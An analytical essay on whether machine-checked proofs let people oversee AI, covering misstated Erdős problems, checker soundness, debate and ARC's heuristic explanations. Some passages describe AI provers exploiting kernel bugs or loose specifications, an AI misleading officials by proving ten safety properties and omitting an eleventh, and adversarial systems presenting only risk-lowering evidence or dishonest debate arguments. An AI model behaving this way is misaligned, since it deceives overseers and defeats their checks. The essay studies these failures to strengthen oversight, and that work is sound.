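*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real AGI safe and adds that such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate under the conditions where present AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This addresses revisions to physics but not the complexity of the world. They acknowledge, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic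 depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models whose errors people can measure. If that worked, ε would be less of a guess, but for now the proposal is mainly a research vision.

### Can a prover fool the checker?

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give several reasons to doubt that any checker is perfectly sound. In the early 2010s, a bug in Coq's kernel briefly let it certify false theorems. In 1994, a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip made it get some divisions wrong. Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler can sabotage a program whose source code is correct. Programmers have formally verified a compiler and the core of an operating system, but both still run on hardware that nobody has fully audited. Yu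 and Jia fear an endless chain of verifiers, each trusted because of another that people cannot inspect either.

In practice, agreement between independent checkers on different machines greatly reduces this risk. Accidental faults are also unlikely to make an invalid proof look valid.

Capable provers raise a different problem, because the errors in their proofs may not be accidental. Training that rewards accepted proofs rewards exploiting a kernel bug as much as proving the theorem, so a system may learn to exploit any bug it can find. The prover must also be unable to change the statement or add assumptions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, led by Google DeepMind. Its maintainers accept a solution only if the kernel accepts it and the proof uses no forbidden axioms. One such axiom is the one Lean uses to implement "sorry", its placeholder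 for a missing proof. With precautions like these, the premise about the checker is easier to defend than the other two.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort lists of numbers and proves that each number in the output is no larger than the next. The kernel can correctly accept this proof even if the program is useless. For example, a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

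The specification also has to require each number to appear equally often in the input and output. If it required only that every number in either list appear in the other, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. With the stronger requirement, only the correctly sorted list meets the specification, but a program could look for it by trying every possible order. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. If running time matters, the specification has to limit it too.

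People can find all these faults without reading a proof, by asking what the specification would allow or by running the program on 3, 1, 2. Reading the proof helps when nobody has thought to do either. The proof for the empty list never uses the input, but any proof about real sorting would have to. A proof that is suspiciously easy, or that leaves a hypothesis unused, is often a sign that the statement is wrong. Lakatos's characters similarly learned from failed steps in Cauchy's proof which conditions Euler's formula needed. But a program can also look for unused hypotheses, so finding this kind of sign does not always require a human reader.

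### Misstated problems in 2025 and 2026

AI provers have repeatedly run into this difficulty on Paul Erdős's problems. In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Problem 124. When Nguyễn (2025) told other Lean users about it in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement.

There were two flaws. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement included an unintended extra hypothesis, which did no harm because Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. The second flaw was more serious. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion, but nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof within hours.

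In the easy version, the bases are distinct whole numbers d₁, d₂ and so on, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. The problem is to decide whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The zeroth power of each base counts as a separate 1, so the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.

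Brown's criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order that starts with 1. If no term is greater than 1 plus the sum of the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. To check this condition for the powers, let N be the next term. For each base d, the powers smaller than N are 1, d, ..., dʲ⁻¹ for some j, and dʲ is at least N. They add up to (dʲ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least N − 1, as the criterion requires.

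Anyone who reads an argument this short should wonder why Erdős thought the question was hard. In this case, understanding the proof is a good way to discover that the statement is wrong.

Other cases are similar. The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof for Problem 480 by exploiting an error in its formalisation. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem was vaguely worded, so when Aristotle proved one version in January 2026, people could not tell whether Erdős had meant that version. They later treated the problem as solved.

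*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of how common this is. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 Erdős problems listed as "open". Aletheia wrote informal proofs and used its own verifier to discard most of them. People reached a definite verdict on 200 of the rest, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem as Erdős intended it. The other 50 mostly relied on a wrong reading of a technical term, because nobody had told Aletheia the problem website's conventions.

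In a Lean discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Joseph Myers pointed out that formalisation could help separate the 63 correct solutions from the 137 flawed ones, but would help less in deciding whether the solutions had proved anything interesting. A kernel would have accepted all 50 misdirected proofs if the formal statements contained the same misreadings. Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Eight of the 13 were already in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

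Reading the proofs would not always have exposed the mistake. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. But Erdős had formulated the problem wrongly in that paper. The researchers discovered this only by consulting outside experts, who needed to know what Erdős was interested in to recognize the error.

#### Finding bad statements

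*Sage* (2026) describes a trick that automated provers often use when somebody encodes a question carelessly. Suppose the question is whether any whole number has a certain property. A formaliser who does not know the answer might write, "Either such a number exists or it does not." The prover can prove this in one step, by the law of excluded middle, without determining which is true. If the question is which numbers have the property, a prover may answer "the numbers that have the property".

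*Formal Conjectures* now requires solvers to fill in an answer separately before proving it. Its maintainers have fixed 291 misstated problems so far. They also use DeepMind's AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and people who inspect the results mainly find misstatements. The collection also includes 2,144 small test statements that check whether definitions behave as they should, much like testing a sorting program on 3, 1, 2.

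People cannot yet leave the checking of formal statements to AI. *Formal Conjectures* uses language models to compare formal statements with their sources, but human reviewers make the decisions. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI self-checking. In one, the area under a curve was supposed to be at most the area of a rectangle, even though the curve was not steadily rising or falling. Such a bound can fail. For example, the area under the curve x(1 − x) between 0 and 1 is 1/6, but a rectangle as high as the curve's left end has area 0. The AI agent kept failing to prove the statements and restructured its proofs more and more drastically until a person found counterexamples.

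All these failures are consistent with the sufficiency argument, which assumes that people understand the statement. But they show that meeting this assumption can take a lot of work. Feng and colleagues found that checking for earlier solutions and for the intended meaning took longer than anything else in their project.

### What overseers need besides correct outputs

If people do understand the statement, the argument depends on whether they only want to avoid wrong outputs. They may want more, since an AI system can mislead people with true theorems. Suppose officials ask an AI system whether a new controller for a power grid is safe. The system could give valid proofs of ten safety properties and omit an eleventh that the controller lacks. To notice the omission, an official would have to know which properties matter, but would not have to follow any of the proofs.

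To foresee the consequences of a result, people also need mainly to understand its statement, though the proof occasionally matters. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If an AI system proved that a fast factoring method exists, the proof would probably contain the method. Anyone deciding whether to publish the proof would need to understand it at least well enough to know whether it did.

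The proof is more useful for working out what happens when a result stops applying. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a program for binary search with an argument that it was correct. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle position, discarding half the list and repeating. The program calculated the middle as (low + high)/2, where low and high are the first and last positions still being searched. Bentley's argument was about whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but many computers store positions in 32 bits, which allows nothing above 2,147,483,647. Positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,400,000,000 then add up to −1,694,967,296, and the program looks for an item at a negative position. Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, drew attention to the bug in 2006.

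In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, Bentley had the wrong world model. His theorem still holds for ordinary whole numbers, but the theorem alone doesn't show what will go wrong on a real computer. Someone who understands the argument knows that it depends on the middle lying between low and high, so they can see what breaks and fix it by calculating low + (high − low)/2 instead. A defender of the sufficiency argument could reply that people should ask an AI prover for a new proof that the program works with 32-bit numbers, which is impossible for the old program. That would work once somebody knew that the model was wrong and had time to wait.

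Understanding an AI system's proofs rarely helps people correct the system, because they need to understand the system itself. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid running neural networks where safety matters. They would use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, to turn what the network has learned into ordinary code that a program can verify. They admit that a system able to translate all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, so they suggest giving the job to a different AI.

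Finally, people have to remain competent to judge. Yu and Jia worry that mathematicians will end up rubber-stamping lists of theorems they cannot follow. Park argues that a society which loses this competence cannot get it back quickly, since training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years and depends on apprenticeship. He says that when a bridge collapses, the question is what the model left out, never whether the certificate was valid. He proposes public offices where mathematicians would examine machine reasoning used in medicine, finance and infrastructure, and paid residencies for explaining major machine-made proofs.

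Park is a mathematician asking for more money for mathematics, and he offers little evidence about how fast competence fades. But the cases above support part of his argument. A person had to construct the counterexamples in *AI4SLT*, and Feng and colleagues needed experts to recognise that Problem 75 was flawed. People presumably acquire this kind of judgment by understanding many proofs, although they need not understand every proof they rely on.

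### Debate

Some claims have no formal proof, or none that anyone can find. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way for people to judge such claims. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one.

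A long sum shows how a judge can reach the right verdict without grasping the whole argument. Suppose one debater says that a million numbers add up to S, and the other denies it. The judge asks the first debater for the totals of the two halves of the list, checks that they add up to S, and asks the opponent which total is wrong. They then repeat this with the half the opponent picks. Twenty rounds are enough to reach a single number, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, so the judge does only twenty additions and looks up one number in the list. If S is wrong, at least one half has a wrong total at every stage, so an opponent who can add will win. If S is right, an honest defender will win.

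A kernel can reject a wrong proof without an opponent, whereas the judge here needs a competent one who is not colluding with the other debater. But debate can work for claims that people have not formalised. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent for human judges, and from 48 to 76 per cent for language models. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in the same year, with language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but on other tasks it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

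Beth Barnes and Christiano raised the best-known objection in 2020. A dishonest debater can offer an argument with a huge number of plausible steps, knowing that one must be wrong but not which. The honest debater may be unable to find the error either, and then the judge cannot tell the argument from a sound one. This cannot happen with the sum, because the opponent can always work out which half is wrong. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version in which one system divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to locate the error. They proved that honest debaters can win without much more computing power than their opponents if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. It is unclear how many real arguments satisfy that condition.

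### Explanations that need not be proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, instead looks for formal explanations of what a neural network does. A program could assess these explanations even if they fall short of proof.

Proofs about neural networks are hard to obtain. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for very small networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Trying every input gave the exact accuracy but made the proof long. Shortening the proof required understanding how the network worked, and the shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy, especially where that understanding was imperfect.

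ARC's method, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described in 2022, treats quantities as independent until somebody gives a reason not to. For example, half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so a first estimate is that an eighth are both. Pointing out that every multiple of 4 is even corrects the estimate to a quarter. An explanation consists of many such observations, and a program calculates the resulting estimate. This might be an estimate of the probability that a network does something catastrophic that it has never done in tests.

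Explanations might also reveal when a system gets an ordinary result for an unusual reason. In ARC's usual example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera normally shows the diamond because it is still there. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the picture is the same, but the usual explanation for it fails. A program might detect this even if no person understood the explanation, which would meet a need that a certificate does not.

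The method can work only if a network's striking behaviour has an explanation to find. ARC has published a conjecture that applies this idea to reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A random circuit therefore sends about 2ⁿ of these inputs to outputs that also end in n zeros, or about 1,000 if n is 10. A circuit is extremely unlikely to send none unless something in its structure prevents it. ARC conjectures that every circuit that sends none has a fairly short explanation that a fast program would accept, and that the same program would reject every proposed explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. The program may still accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation does not prove that a circuit has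 it.

Practical results are modest so far. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. A method based on the models' internal activity beat ordinary random testing, but a more selective way of sampling inputs did better still. In January 2026 ARC released a set of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with many billions in leading language models. The largest one that ARC's researchers thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters, and they had tried and failed to understand one with 432.

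Explanations of this kind also protect less well against an adversarial system than proofs do. Such a system could present only the observations that lower the estimated risk. It would gain nothing by leaving steps out of a proof, because the kernel rejects a proof with a gap.

### Yu and Jia's agenda for proofs beyond comprehension

Yu and Jia want to keep people involved by producing reduced versions of enormous proofs. Each verifier, a person or a program, has a budget β for time and effort and a tolerance δ for lost meaning. Their principle of "human understandability" requires every proof to have some version that stays within both limits and satisfies the verifier. For the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, a person might read a summary of the main contradiction and check a few parts. Cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the text they stand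 for, would replace everything else.

They concede that there is no standard way to measure lost meaning. Without one, the principle requires very little, since anybody willing to tolerate enough loss could accept a one-sentence summary. It also requires verifiers to accept some version of each proof, but does not require them to reject persuasive versions of faulty ones. A fingerprint does not solve this problem, because it shows only that nobody has changed the hidden part. People would still need a kernel to check all of the hidden part to know that it is correct.

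Yu and Jia say that checking random samples of a huge proof gives little assurance, because even billions of samples would cover a negligible fraction of it. This is true of ordinary proofs, where random checks can easily miss a single bad step. But since the early 1990s computer scientists have known how to rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that can be checked by sampling. If the theorem has no proof of the claimed length, every attempted proof in this form contains so many errors that a few random checks will probably find one. This makes certification easier but doesn't help people understand the proof.

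Yu and Jia's proposal is therefore best read as a plan to publish summaries alongside certified proofs. That would be useful, but somebody still has to write a good summary. Yu and Jia accept that some proofs may not have one, and they suspect that AI systems are already producing proofs that nobody can compress much. The first version of the Riemann hypothesis proof looked like an example until people at Anthropic shortened it by 99.6 per cent.

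### Outputs with no formal statement

Mathematics is unusually well suited to relying on certificates. Gamburd observes that a proof checker can give an AI system feedback on whether it has succeeded, whereas in other fields companies have to pay people to judge the output. Most of what AI systems produce, such as a diagnosis, a summary of a contract or advice to a minister, comes with no formal statement that a program could check.

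One of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples is a guaranteed safe system for medical diagnosis. Its specification requires it to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model is a model of the human body and its environment. This specification describes what patients want, but no program could check whether the system meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask how anyone would specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

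Narrower properties are more promising. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also discuss translating software between programming languages, where the old program largely specifies what the new one must do. Engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole self-driving car even though they cannot formally define what its cameras should recognise.

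People who rely on such guarantees can leave the proofs to machines, but they will probably have more trouble getting the statements right than mathematicians do. Erdős's problems are short and use standard terms, yet 50 of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions did not solve the problem he meant. If nobody can write the statement, a kernel has nothing to certify. A person then has to follow enough of the reasoning to judge it, or use a method such as debate, which offers no comparable guarantee.
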